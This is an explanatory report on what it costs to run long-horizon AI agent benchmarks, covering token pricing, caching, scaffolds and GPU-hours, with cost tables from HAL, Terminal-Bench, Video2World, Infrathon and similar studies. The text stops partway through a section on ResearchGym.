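# What it costs to run long-horizon AI agent benchmarks

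## What a benchmark run involves and what its bill includes

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps through tools such as a command line or a web browser. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as repairing a fault in a software project or replicating a research paper, and a rule for deciding which attempts succeed. A benchmark is called long-horizon when its tasks take many steps. Every step costs money. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists costs from 12 cents to about $9,500 for running one agent through one benchmark.

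### One coding task, from prompt to grade

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for teams that build such tests, describes an invented coding task. The agent has to fix a login system that lets people in when they leave the password field empty.

The evaluator first starts a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine that holds a copy of the project's code. The scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions, then sends the model a description of the fault and a list of the available tools. The model replies with text, perhaps a request to read the files that handle authentication. The scaffold carries out the request in the sandbox, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The model might next edit a file, run the project's tests, read the error message and try another edit. This cycle repeats until the model signals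 that the work is finished or the agent reaches a limit on steps, time or money.

A rollout is one attempt by one agent at one task (Anthropic calls it a "trial"). The model and the scaffold produce the result together, so an evaluator who changes only the scaffold is testing a different agent, and the cost will usually change too.

Grading comes last. In Anthropic's example, two automatic tests check that the repaired system rejects an empty password and a missing one. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real faults from Python projects, also grades with tests, and a solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking any that passed before. Anthropic's example also has a second language model mark the quality of the code against a written rubric. Both the test environment and the grading model count as judges here. Tests need a little machine time, while a grading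 model needs tokens if a provider hosts it or GPU time if the evaluator runs it. In *PlaylistEval* (2026), a study of models that judge video, a single pass with 17 judges cost $340.16, of which $245.39 went to hosted models and $94.77 to 23.7 hours on GPUs.

A run is one pass by one agent configuration through every task in the benchmark. A sweep is a set of runs over several models, scaffolds or benchmarks.

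### How providers charge for the model

Model providers charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about four characters, or three quarters of a word, in English. OpenAI describes its charge as the sum of the charges for input, cached input and output tokens, each at its own rate. Input is everything the scaffold sends. Output is everything the model writes, including reasoning the user may never see. Google, for example, bills "thinking tokens" at the output price. Output tokens cost more than input tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page gives a list price (the public price before discounts or credits) of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

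Each call an agent makes normally resends the conversation so far, so total input grows faster than the number of steps. Prompt caching reduces the cost by discounting input that the model has already processed in an earlier call. For Claude Fable 5.2, cached input costs $0.20 per million tokens instead of $8, a fortieth of the full price. For many older Claude models, the cached price is a tenth of the full price.

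The discount comes with storage charges and time limits. According to Anthropic's *Pricing* page, storing text costs 1.25 times the ordinary input price for five minutes and twice the ordinary price for an hour. If an agent waits ten minutes for a test suite to finish, a five-minute cache can expire, which means paying for the whole conversation again. Google instead charges for storage by the hour.

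Anthropic gives the example of a one-hour coding session on Claude Opus 5 that uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens. At list price, the tokens cost $0.625 and the hour of session time costs $0.08, for a total of $0.705. If 40,000 of the input tokens are read from the cache, the total falls to $0.525.

### The cost identity

The same arithmetic extends to a whole benchmark:

> **Cost of a run = tasks × trials × (input, cached and output tokens at their prices + sandbox hours + GPU-hours + grading) + discarded runs**

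"Trials" means the number of rollouts per task. With five trials, the identity gives the cost of five runs, which publications may still report as one evaluation. Everything inside the bracket is an average per rollout, with hours multiplied by their hourly rates. The average has to be the mean because a few rollouts that run until they hit the limit can cost far more than the typical one. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor in use, or reserved, for one hour, and the GPU term is zero for most tasks in which the agent only edits code or browses. Small tool fees can be included in the sandbox term. Anthropic, for instance, charges $10 per thousand web searches. "Discarded runs" covers money spent on rollouts that never reach the published result, for example because a sandbox crashed. The identity leaves out salaries and the cost of writing the benchmark.

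Suppose an evaluator tests one agent on 40 coding tasks, with these entirely hypothetical figures for an average rollout:

| Item | Quantity | Price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 100,000 tokens | $2 per million | $0.20 |
| Cached input | 1,000,000 tokens | $0.20 per million | $0.20 |
| Output | 20,000 tokens | $10 per million | $0.20 |
| Sandbox | half an hour | $0.10 per hour | $0.05 |
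| GPU | none | – | $0.00 |
| Judge | one grading | $0.10 each | $0.10 |
| **One rollout** | | | **$0.75** |

At $0.75 per trial, running each of the 40 tasks once costs $30, and running each five times costs $150. If another 20 rollouts crash just before grading, at a cost of $0.65 each, they add $13 and bring the bill to $163.

Small changes in the set-up can change this total a lot. Without caching, all 1.1 million input tokens cost the full $2 per million, and the total rises from $163 to $559. If the tasks involve training a model, and each rollout occupies a $3-an-hour GPU for two hours, the total with caching is $1,483, almost 90% of it for GPU time.

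### What "one run" can mean

The word "run" has no settled meaning in the literature. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) counts 4,939 runs, each of one model on one test scenario. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) uses "run" both for a single attempt at a single task and for a pass through a whole benchmark. Hugging Face uses it for one agent across all tasks. A figure of "$4 per run" could therefore be the price of one attempt at one task or of an entire evaluation.

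The number of tasks matters as much. The original SWE-bench has over 2,000, while SWE-bench Verified Mini has 50. A paper could describe a pass through either one as a SWE-bench run, but with a spending limit of $4 per task, the original could cost more than $8,000 and the small version at most $200.

Hugging Face's cost table has a column for the cost of a single evaluation and specifies what each figure covers, which varies widely. The figure for MLE-Bench, where agents enter machine-learning competitions, assumes one trial per task, while the figure for ResearchGym, where agents do research projects, assumes three. For The Well, a collection of physics simulations, the column lists both about $2,400 for testing one model design and about $9,600 for testing four.

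Most published costs are token counts multiplied by list prices, so they may differ from what anyone paid. *MedHELM* (2025), a benchmark of medical tasks, also assumes that every model writes the longest answer allowed, which makes its figures upper bounds. Those figures, such as $805 for GPT-4o mini and $1,806 for DeepSeek R1, include the cost of the models that do the grading. Hugging Face's highest figure for GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require browsing and other tools, is $2,829 "before caching", so an evaluator with a working cache would have paid less.

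A model rarely has a single list price. One version of OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list had four input prices for GPT-6 Astra, from $5 to $60 per million tokens, depending on the class of service. Anthropic halves the token price for requests it can process later in a batch, but this rarely suits agents, which need each reply before they can take the next step. The discount is also unavailable on Anthropic's own hosted agent sessions. Anthropic negotiates volume discounts and may give academic ones. Prices also change over time. Google's token prices for Gemini 3.8 Flash double on 1 January 2027, so the tokens for a December run will cost twice as much if it is repeated in January.

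The reported cost of the same GPU time also depends on the rental rate assumed. *LongCapHarness* (2026) uses $3.85 an hour for Nvidia's H100, a data-centre processor, while Hugging Face uses $2.50.

### Paying for evaluation before agents

Before agents, most benchmarks scored a model's answer to a question. The best public record of what this cost is HELM, an evaluation that Liang and colleagues at Stanford published in 2022. They tested 30 language models on 42 scenarios, including question answering, summarisation and toxic text detection. This took 17.4 million queries and 12.2 billion tokens, or about 700 tokens per query.

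For models sold through an API, the paper lists costs from $85 to $10,926 per model. For open models, which the researchers had to run themselves, it lists 540 to 4,200 GPU-hours. The $85 figure is a little misleading because that model, OpenAI's code-cushman-001, wrote only code and answered about a tenth as many queries as the text models did. The cheapest text model cost $168. The most expensive, AI21's J1-Jumbo, cost 65 times as much even though it processed fewer tokens. Its price was about $33 per million tokens, compared with 40 cents for the cheapest text model.

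GPU-hours are also hard to compare when models run on different hardware. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, used 860 GPU-hours, while the much larger GPT-NeoX used 540 for almost the same number of queries. This is probably because GPT-J spent about 90% of its hours on 2080 Ti cards, an older consumer model, while GPT-NeoX spent most of its hours on faster A100s.

Liang and colleagues give totals of $38,001 and about 19,500 GPU-hours for HELM. The GPU-hour column matches its total, but the dollar column adds up to $43,230. It matches the stated total only if the $1,743 listed for each of four Cohere models is counted once instead of four times. A Hugging Face article puts all of HELM at roughly $100,000, which is probably too high. Reaching that figure from $38,001 would mean valuing every GPU-hour at more than $3. That is above the article's own rate for the newer H100, and over a fifth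 of the hours were on 2080 Ti cards.

Model providers covered the Stanford group's $38,001 by donating API credits, and the researchers calculated the dollar figures from current prices. The providers also covered the cost of three private models, for which the paper gives no amount. Even with these donations, the researchers sampled only one completion per prompt when testing whether models reproduce copyrighted text, "due to token credit constraints", and they warn that the result may be underpowered.

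HELM measured efficiency along with accuracy, but the early agent leaderboards mostly ranked by accuracy alone. Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that this could not work for agents. Because a language model's output is partly random, an agent can raise its score simply by trying again, so such a ranking favors whoever spends the most. Their example is AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, whose accuracy rose from close to 0% to over 15% with a thousand retries and over 30% with a million.

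"AI Agents That Matter" compared three published agents, Reflexion, LDB and LATS, with some very simple strategies on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. One strategy, "warming", asks the same model again when its code fails the example tests, up to five times, with slightly more randomness each time. Another, "escalation", starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure. Over five repetitions of the experiment, warming was about as accurate as the best of the three agents. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more.

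This is strong evidence about HumanEval but weaker evidence about long tasks, because the simple strategies rely on example tests to determine when to stop, and many long tasks have no such tests. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that elaborate agents may be useful on harder problems such as those in SWE-bench. Even if they are, cost should be reported, because without it nobody can tell a better agent from one that makes more attempts. Later work took up the idea. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) records cost beside accuracy for every run, and *ParetoSaddler* (2026) tunes scaffolds for both at once.

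Kapoor and colleagues concede that dollars are an awkward unit for science, because prices fall over time and a large company may be able to serve its model more cheaply than a small one. They would rather control for computation when comparing models as a research question, but the dollar cost is what matters to someone choosing an agent to use. They suggest publishing input and output token counts next to the dollar figure, so that anyone can recalculate the cost at current prices.

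For today's agents, the input and output token counts are not enough to price a rollout. The rollout in the hypothetical example used 1.1 million input tokens, a million of them from the cache, and 20,000 output tokens. Its tokens cost $0.60, but someone who didn't know about the cached tokens would calculate $2.40.

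## Token bills for agents that use software and the web

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), published in 2025 by a team led from Princeton University, is the fullest public account of agents' token bills. It covers 21,730 rollouts with nine models on nine benchmarks. The rollouts cost about $40,000 in total, an average of $1.84 each, but single runs cost from a few cents to thousands of dollars.

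### How HAL measured costs

The nine benchmarks come from four areas. On the web, agents do tasks such as applying filters on shopping sites (Online Mind2Web), carry out longer errands (AssistantBench) and answer questions that require searching (GAIA). In science, they reproduce the results of published papers (CORE-Bench Hard), analyse data (ScienceAgentBench) and implement scientific algorithms (SciCode). The coding benchmarks are SWE-bench Verified Mini and USACO, a set of competition problems. In customer service, agents work for an airline (TAU-bench Airline).

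For most benchmarks, the researchers used scaffolds from earlier work. On three of them, they also tried a general-purpose scaffold of their own. They logged the tokens used in every model call and calculated the cost from list prices on 24 September 2025. They ran most combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark only once because more runs would have cost too much.

The dollar figures are approximate. HAL charged every token at the full price even though SWE-Agent, the main scaffold for SWE-bench Verified Mini, caches its input, so those costs are too high. HAL's token count also probably leaves out some of the text that agents send again with each call. Dividing the $40,000 total by the 2.5 billion tokens counted gives $16 per million, which is more than the input price of the most expensive model in the study, and input normally makes up most of an agent's tokens.

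Hugging Face compiled cost ranges for seven of the nine benchmarks from the live leaderboard in April 2026. A run cost $0.19 to $77 on ScienceAgentBench, $0.31 to $180 on TAU-bench Airline, and $0.12 to $625 on SciCode. It cost $2 to $510 on CORE-Bench Hard, $4 to $1,600 on SWE-bench Verified Mini, and $5 to $1,610 on Online Mind2Web. GAIA had the widest range in dollars, from $7.80 to $2,829.

Benchmarks differ in cost partly because they have different numbers of tasks. In the HAL paper, Online Mind2Web had the highest average cost, over $450 a run, and ScienceAgentBench had the lowest, $13. But Online Mind2Web has 300 tasks, so its $1,577 run with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $5.26 a task. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $1,351 on the 50 tasks of SWE-bench Verified Mini, or $27 a task, without any discount for caching. The researchers never ran Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they estimated that it would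 cost about $20,000, half as much as everything else combined.

The live leaderboard, Princeton University's *HAL*, has since grown to 26,597 rollouts. The team has paused adding new models so it can work on measuring how reliable agents are, and the newest model among the top entries is Claude Opus 4.5. Running only the top-ranked agent on each of the nine benchmarks would cost about $1,200 at the prices shown, including $464 for SWE-bench Verified Mini.

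Hugging Face also cites an "independent reproduction" by Franck Ndzomga that cost $46,000 for 242 runs. The similar total supports the order of magnitude, but Ndzomga is one of HAL's authors, so the reproduction is not much of an outside check.

### Token price, scaffold and reasoning effort

Even when the tasks stay the same, the bill depends on the model's token price, the scaffold and how much reasoning the model does.

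Token prices differ widely between models. In HAL, the price per million tokens ranged from $0.10 for input and $0.40 for output with Gemini 2.0 Flash to $15 and $75 with Claude Opus 4.1, a ratio of 150 for input and 188 for output. The gap is still large in more recent papers. *DuoCook* (2026), a benchmark modelled on the cooking game Overcooked, lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 for input and $50 for output. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which compares scaffolds, lists DeepSeek-V4-Flash at $0.14 and $0.28, so GPT-6 Astra is 71 times as expensive for input and 179 times as expensive for output.

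HAL separates price from token use by drawing two Pareto frontiers for each benchmark, which contain the agents with the best accuracy for a given number of tokens or dollars. Opus 4.1 is on the token frontier in three of the eight benchmarks it ran, but on the dollar frontier in only one. In at least two benchmarks, therefore, its price kept it off the dollar frontier despite its efficient use of tokens. Dollar results can go out of date quickly. When the HAL paper appeared, the price of OpenAI's o3 had fallen by 80% since its release.

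The 2026 results from the scientific version of Terminal-Bench, a family of benchmarks in which agents use a command line, show the effect of price more directly. Several models attempted the same 70 tasks three times each. Claude Fable 5 used 6.4 billion tokens and cost $14,200, or $2.22 per million tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol used 8.4 billion tokens and cost $4,200, or 50 cents per million. Fable 5 cost more than three times as much despite using about a quarter fewer tokens. Harness-Bench lists Sol's price per million tokens as 40 cents for cached input and $4 for new input, so nearly all of Sol's tokens must have come from the cache.

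Expensive models sometimes offset part of their higher price by using fewer tokens. GPT-6 Astra's list price is 2.5 times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, but Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, found that Astra cost only about 60% more per task on its general Intelligence Index. On the firm's Coding Agent Index, Astra used a third as many tokens as Sol and cost about 15% more per task. Weaker models can use far more tokens than stronger ones. In *Solve Vision with Code* (2026), agents attempted 500 visual problems by writing code that produced a video. GPT-6 Astra used 57,000 input tokens per problem and scored 0.923. The open-weight model GLM-5 used 1.57 million, 27 times as many, and scored 0.572.

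The effect of the scaffold is harder to isolate because many published comparisons also change the model. HAL's best-known example compares two runs on Online Mind2Web. GPT-5 with SeeAct, a scaffold that works from screenshots, cost $171 and completed 42% of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use, a browser automation framework, cost $1,577 and completed 40%. The HAL paper attributes this ninefold difference to the scaffold, although the two runs also used different models at different prices. In HAL's results, Claude models did better with Browser-Use and OpenAI models did better with SeeAct, which suggests that the scaffold's effect depends on the model.

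The same problem affects a figure from Exgentic, a project that evaluates complete agents. Hugging Face reports that Exgentic spent $22,000 on a sweep of agent configurations and found a 33-fold spread in cost on identical tasks, which Hugging Face attributes to the choice of scaffold. But Exgentic's *Open Agent Leaderboard* treats the model, the tools and the planning strategy as one system, so some of the spread may come from the models. The figure is good evidence that the task list alone is not enough to predict a bill, but it probably overstates the effect of changing only the scaffold.

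DuoCook is closer to a controlled test because it ran the same models in several set-ups on 20 maps each. Claude Opus 5 cost $4.61 per episode with a notebook, $4.06 without it and $1.93 in a minimal set-up. GPT-6 Astra cost $5.41, $5.01 and $3.32 in the same set-ups. The most expensive set-up thus cost 2.4 times as much as the cheapest for Claude Opus 5 and 1.6 times as much for GPT-6 Astra. Cost also varied with the scaffold in HAL, where the general-purpose scaffold was cheaper than the specialised one in 20 of 24 comparisons with the same model. It was also usually less accurate, including in 11 of 12 comparisons on SWE-bench Verified Mini.

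Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much reasoning text a model produces before it acts. HAL tested four models at a lower and a higher setting, and the higher setting did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. The effect on cost also varied. On USACO, o4-mini cost $25 at low effort and $77 at high effort, and its score rose from 53% to 65%. On Online Mind2Web, high effort raised the cost of Claude Sonnet 4 by only 2%, and its score fell slightly.

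A run at high reasoning effort can cost less than one without it. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost $464 with the high setting and $506 without it, perhaps because more reasoning led to fewer wasted steps. It also scored 72% instead of 68%, but that difference is only two tasks, and each setting was run once. Newer models offer a wider range of settings. Artificial Analysis measured $0.82 per task for GPT-6 Astra at low effort and $3.26 at maximum effort, so if a published cost omits the effort setting, it can be off by a factor of about four for someone using a different one.

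### What current models cost

Because HAL has paused, the best figures for 2026 models come from individual benchmarks. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for Interactive World Modeling from Embodied Videos* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account. Its benchmark, Video2World, has 222 tasks. In each task, the agent watches a video of a robot or a person handling objects, then writes a simulation of the scene and the commands for a robot to repeat the action. The agent gets one attempt per task, with a limit of three hours and a nominal limit of $60.

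Running nine agents through all 222 tasks cost about $9,700 in model use and took 1,044 hours of agent time. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 each cost about $14 per task and together accounted for about 63% of the spending. Fable 5.1 had the highest overall score, 48.5 out of 100. GPT-6 Astra came second with 43.6 and cost $6.40 per task, less than half as much as Opus 5, which scored 41.6.

The ranking changes if only completed tasks count, because the overall score also includes the accuracy of shapes and movements. Opus 5 then comes second with 16.0% and Astra third with 10.7%, so the two most expensive agents take the first two places.

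The $9,700 total is an extrapolation from average costs. Tang and colleagues used billed amounts for the seven agents they ran through OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many models, and multiplied tokens by list prices for Fable 5.1 and Astra. The total excludes 286 GPU-hours for grading. The median Astra rollout cost $3.91, against a mean of $6.40, so a budget based on the median would have been almost 40% too low for Astra.

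Terminal-Bench publishes costs for a more conventional set of tasks. Version 2.1 has 89 tasks, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, and the standard command runs each one five times. The 17 entries on the leaderboard cost between $134 and $2,059 each. If those amounts cover all 445 rollouts, the average cost per rollout ranged from $0.30 to $4.63.

The lowest figure, for Grok 4.5, may be unreliable. The Terminal-Bench team left that model out of a later cost chart for version 3.0 because of a cost-reporting problem with the Cursor scaffold. The next cheapest entry cost $198.

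A rollout with Claude Fable 5 cost about $1.24 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, assuming that the total covers all trials, and about $68 on the scientific tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science. The price of running one Terminal-Bench release is therefore not a reliable basis for budgeting another.

*WebArena-Pro* (2026) reports the cost of running web agents on 300 tasks with each of five combinations of model and scaffold. Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol was the cheapest at $166, and GenericAgent with Claude Opus 4.7 was the most expensive at about $800. Two combinations used the same scaffold, OpenCode, so their costs are easier to compare. Qwen 3.8 Max Prime cost $689 and Kimi 3.1 Pro cost $340. These totals include retries and recovery runs but not the cost of hosting the websites. In the four runs with coding agents, the judge added less than $4.

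Artificial Analysis reports an average cost per task instead of a total, dividing the cost of running its whole Intelligence Index by the number of tasks. Since June 2026, it has also reported how cached input affects that cost. In September, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had the same score on the index, but GPT-6 Astra cost $3.26 per task and Claude Fable 5.1 cost $7.63. The index combines several evaluations, so neither figure is the cost of any particular benchmark.

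ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which tests agents in unfamiliar interactive environments, plots scores against cost per task. It includes only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, so it doesn't show what more spending could achieve. ARC Prize accepts results from two scaffolds. The standard one carries forward notes that the model chooses to keep, while the other preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations. Comparisons of ARC-AGI-3 costs should use the same scaffold throughout.

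Published figures differ partly because papers calculate costs differently. *DuoCook* found that list prices underestimated the cost of a model accessed through OpenRouter, because the service may send requests to more expensive providers. Tang and colleagues disabled such changes of provider. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), which compares scaffolds on SWE-bench tasks, applies the same fixed token prices to every scaffold and averages the cost over three full runs. Fixed prices keep the comparison fair even if a provider changes its prices halfway through, although the result may no longer match an invoice.

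The table also includes *VibeVideoBench* (2026) and *BVB* (2026), in which agents make videos or animated scenes with code. Blank cells repeat the entry above, and a dash means there is no comparable figure. For *VibeVideoBench* and *DuoCook*, the cost of a run is the average cost per task multiplied by the number of tasks. Scores are comparable only within a benchmark.

| Benchmark | Date | Model and scaffold | Tasks × trials | Score | Cost of run | Per rollout | What the cost covers |
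|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton University: Online Mind2Web | 2025 | GPT-5 Medium, SeeAct | 300 × 1 | 42.3% | $171 | $0.57 | Tokens at list price |
| | | Claude Sonnet 4, Browser-Use | | 40.0% | $1,577 | $5.26 | |
| Hugging Face: GAIA | 2025 | o3 Medium, HAL generalist | Public set × 1 | 28.5% | $2,828 | – | Tokens, before caching |
| Princeton University: GAIA | 2025–26 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, HAL generalist | Public set × 1 | 74.5% | $178 | – | Tokens at list price |
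| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 2025–26 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 High, SWE-Agent | 50 × 1 | 72.0% | $464 | $9.28 | Tokens, no cache discount |
| | 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, SWE-Agent | | 68.0% | $1,351 | $27.03 | |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 2025–26 | Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code | 45 × 1 | 77.8% | $87 | $1.94 | Tokens at list price |
| ScienceAgentBench | 2025 | o3 Medium, SAB Self-Debug | 102 × 1 | 33.3% | $12 | $0.11 | Tokens at list price |
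| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89 × 5 | 83.8% | $553 | $1.24 | Total for the entry, assumed to cover all trials |
| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | | 78.9% | $287 | $0.64 | |
| | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Terra | | 78.4% | $421 | $0.95 | |
| | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | | 75.7% | $241 | $0.54 | |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Aug 2026 | Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 70 × 3 | 30.0% | $7,000 | $33 | Total evaluation cost, no breakdown |
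| | | GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | | 22.4% | $4,200 | $20 | |
| | | Claude Fable 5, Claude Code | | 21.4% | $14,200 | $68 | |
| Artificial Analysis: Intelligence Index | Sept 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, max effort | Index average | 53 | – | $3.26 per task | Total cost divided by tasks, with cached input |
| | | Claude Fable 5.1, max effort | | 53 | – | $7.63 per task | |
| Coding Agent Index | Sept 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Codex, max effort | Index average | 62 | – | $7.09 per task | Average cost per task |
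| *BVB* | Sept 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Average per scene | 53.7 semantic, 88.6 perceptual | – | $1.26 | Model use, no grading |
| | | GLM-5.3-Flash, xhigh effort | | 50.8 semantic, 78.7 perceptual | – | $0.02 | |
| *DuoCook* | Oct 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, with notebook | 20 × 1 | – | $108 | $5.41 | Tokens at list price, with retries |
| | | Claude Opus 5, with notebook | | – | $92 | $4.61 | |
| Video2World, by Tang and colleagues | Oct 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 222 × 1 | 48.5 | $3,115 | $14.03 | Tokens at list price, no grading |
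| | | GPT-6 Astra, Codex | | 43.6 | $1,421 | $6.40 | |
| | | Claude Opus 5, OpenCode | | 41.6 | $3,070 | $13.83 | Amount billed, no grading |
| | | Kimi K3, OpenCode | | 33.2 | $1,223 | $5.51 | |
| | | GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenCode | | 31.0 | $309 | $1.39 | |
| | | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, OpenCode | | 30.5 | $51 | $0.23 | |
| | | Gemini 3.8 Flash, OpenCode | | 30.1 | $340 | $1.53 | |
| | | Qwen3.8 Max, OpenCode | | 26.6 | $149 | $0.67 | |
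| | | GLM-5.3 Flash, OpenCode | | 25.7 | $69 | $0.31 | |
| *VibeVideoBench* | Oct 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 239 × 1 | – | $3,676 | $15.38 | Tokens at list price |
| | | GPT-6 Astra | | 4.11 | $1,957 | $8.19 | |
| | | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | | 3.91 | $112 | $0.47 | |
| | | GLM-5.3-Flash | | 2.79 | $76 | $0.32 | |
| *WebArena-Pro* | Nov 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, GenericAgent | 300 × 1 | – | about $800 | $2.67 | Model use with retries, no hosting |
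| | | Qwen 3.8 Max Prime, OpenCode | | – | $689 | $2.30 | |
| | | Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code | | – | $386 | $1.29 | |
| | | Kimi 3.1 Pro, OpenCode | | – | $340 | $1.13 | |
| | | GPT 6.1 Sol, Codex | | – | $166 | $0.55 | |

### Spending and scores

The most expensive run is often not the best one. On GAIA, o3 with HAL's general-purpose scaffold cost $2,828 and scored 28.5%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the same scaffold cost $178 and scored 74.5%. Two agents tied for the top score on SciCode, 9.2%, but one cost $111 and the other $1.74. Across all nine HAL benchmarks, the most expensive model tested was on the frontier of accuracy against dollar cost only once.

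On six of HAL's nine benchmarks, agents that used more tokens tended to be more accurate. Cost in dollars predicts accuracy less well than token count because it also depends on each provider's prices. An agent can be on the frontier without a high score. Gemini 2.0 Flash is on it in seven of the nine benchmarks, largely because it costs so little, and its place there is little help to an evaluator who needs the most capable agent.

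The 2026 figures are mixed on whether systems that cost more to run also score higher. A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, with 1 for identical orderings and 0 for no relation. *VibeVideoBench* reports a rank correlation of 0.55 between cost and score across nine systems, which could easily be chance with so few systems (p = 0.13). The correlation is about 0.30 for the 17 entries on Terminal-Bench 2.1, calculated from the published figures.

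Video2World is an exception, with a rank correlation of about 0.85 between cost and score, though Tang and colleagues point out that the two do not rise together in every case. The nine agents tested use models ranging from very cheap to the most expensive available, and across such a wide range, more expensive models tend to be better. Price is a much poorer guide among agents of similar ability. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 30.5 on Video2World, against 31.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol, at a sixth of the cost.

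The last few points can also be very expensive. On *VibeVideoBench*, GPT-6 Astra scored 4.11 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 3.91, but Astra cost 17 times as much per task. On *BVB*, Astra cost about 52 times as much per scene as GLM-5.3-Flash. It scored three points higher on the semantic measure and ten points higher on the perceptual one, so whether the extra cost was justified depends on what the evaluator wanted to measure. Hugging Face cites a similar result from CLEAR, a 2025 study of six agents on 300 business tasks, in which the most accurate configurations cost 4.4 to 10.8 times as much as efficient alternatives with comparable performance.

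Spending more sometimes brings no measurable gain. The top two entries on Terminal-Bench 2.1 scored 83.8% and 83.1%, each with a margin of error of more than one percentage point, but the first cost $553 and the second $2,059.

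## GPU-hours when the task is to train or optimise models

Switching to a cheaper model can cut an agent's token bill by a factor of a hundred or more. It reduces the total cost by much less when the task is to train a model, or to speed up the software that trains and runs models, because the agent has to test its ideas on GPUs. A two-hour training job on a rented GPU costs the same whichever model started it, so GPU rental sets a minimum cost for these benchmarks regardless of token prices.

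The agent can account for a small share of a project's time and cost. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), a case study of about ten weeks, queueing and training took roughly 90% of the time. The project used about 2,400 GPU-hours and, by a rough estimate, tens of millions of tokens. At GPT-6 Astra's list price of $10 per million input tokens, each ten million tokens would cost $100. The GPU time would cost $2,400 even at $1 an hour.

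### Infrathon and its reserved GPUs

The clearest accounts of GPU time come from 2026. *Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can improve the software that trains and serves AI models. Eleven of its 25 tasks concern single operations, such as a type of matrix multiplication, and have a 12-hour limit. The other 14 concern larger components or whole training and serving systems, and have a 24-hour limit. Six models each attempted every task once, for a total of 150 rollouts (the paper calls them runs).

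Most scores, such as operations per second, have no fixed maximum, so an agent can always try to improve its score. If it tries to finish early, the scaffold prompts it to continue. Every rollout is therefore meant to use its full 12 or 24 hours.

The agent works on one set of GPUs and submits its solutions to a judge, which runs private tests on another set. One task also needs GPUs to serve a fixed model whose requests the agent has to schedule. Hu and colleagues calculate the budget for a rollout like this:

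> **GPU-hours = hours allowed × (GPUs for the agent + GPUs for the judge + GPUs for serving)**

All the GPUs are Nvidia H100s with 80 GB of memory. Most of the 12-hour tasks use one GPU for the agent and one for the judge, for a total of 24 GPU-hours. In the KVzip KV Scoring task, the agent writes a method for deciding which parts of a language model's working memory to keep. The agent has one GPU and the judge has seven, for 24 hours, so a rollout takes 192 GPU-hours.

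The 150 rollouts used 11,376 GPU-hours: 4,320 for the agents' work, 6,768 for judging and 288 for serving. Judging takes the largest share because of three tasks in which the judge has six or seven GPUs and the agent has one. If the judge had only one GPU in those tasks too, judging and the agents' work would take the same number of GPU-hours.

These GPU-hours are reserved time, so an evaluator who rents the machines also pays for them when they are idle. The agent's GPU may be idle while the model generates a response, and the judge's GPUs are idle between submissions. Several rollouts could perhaps share a judge, but agents would then wait longer for their scores, and that wait counts against their time limit.

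Running one model through all 25 tasks takes 1,896 GPU-hours, or $4,740 at $2.50 an hour, whatever the model's token price. Hu and colleagues recorded 36.4 million tokens of visible output across the 150 rollouts. At $50 per million, GPT-6 Astra's output price, those tokens would cost about $1,800, compared with $28,000 for the GPUs. The real token bill must be higher, perhaps much higher, because the count excludes hidden reasoning and all input.

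One way to save money is to give the agents less time. GPT-6 Astra led the overall ranking after a quarter of the time, and Claude Opus 5.5 led at the halfway point. The order of the six models at halfway was the same at every later check, so someone who wanted only that order could have stopped there and saved 5,688 GPU-hours, or about $14,000. The scores would have been lower, since 135 of the 150 rollouts improved in the second half. The typical gain was about 3%, but 33 rollouts gained more than 10%. Three tasks also had a different leader at halfway than at the end. An agent that knows it has only half the time may also work differently from the start.

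Hu and colleagues also compared one full-length rollout with the best of four rollouts that each had a quarter of the time, using two models on six tasks. The best short rollout reached 102.6% of the long rollout's performance on single operations, but only 77.3% on whole systems. This comparison took another 2,592 GPU-hours, or $6,480 at $2.50 an hour. Splitting the time doesn't reduce the GPU bill, although the four short rollouts can run in parallel and finish sooner.

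### API fees and GPU time side by side

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) is a research benchmark designed to run without a cluster. It uses five papers from 2025 conferences and gives agents the data, the evaluation code and the earlier methods for each, but not the method the paper introduced. The agent has to devise its own method and beat the earlier ones. In the main experiment, each rollout was limited to $10 in API fees and 12 hours on one A100, an older data-centre GPU.

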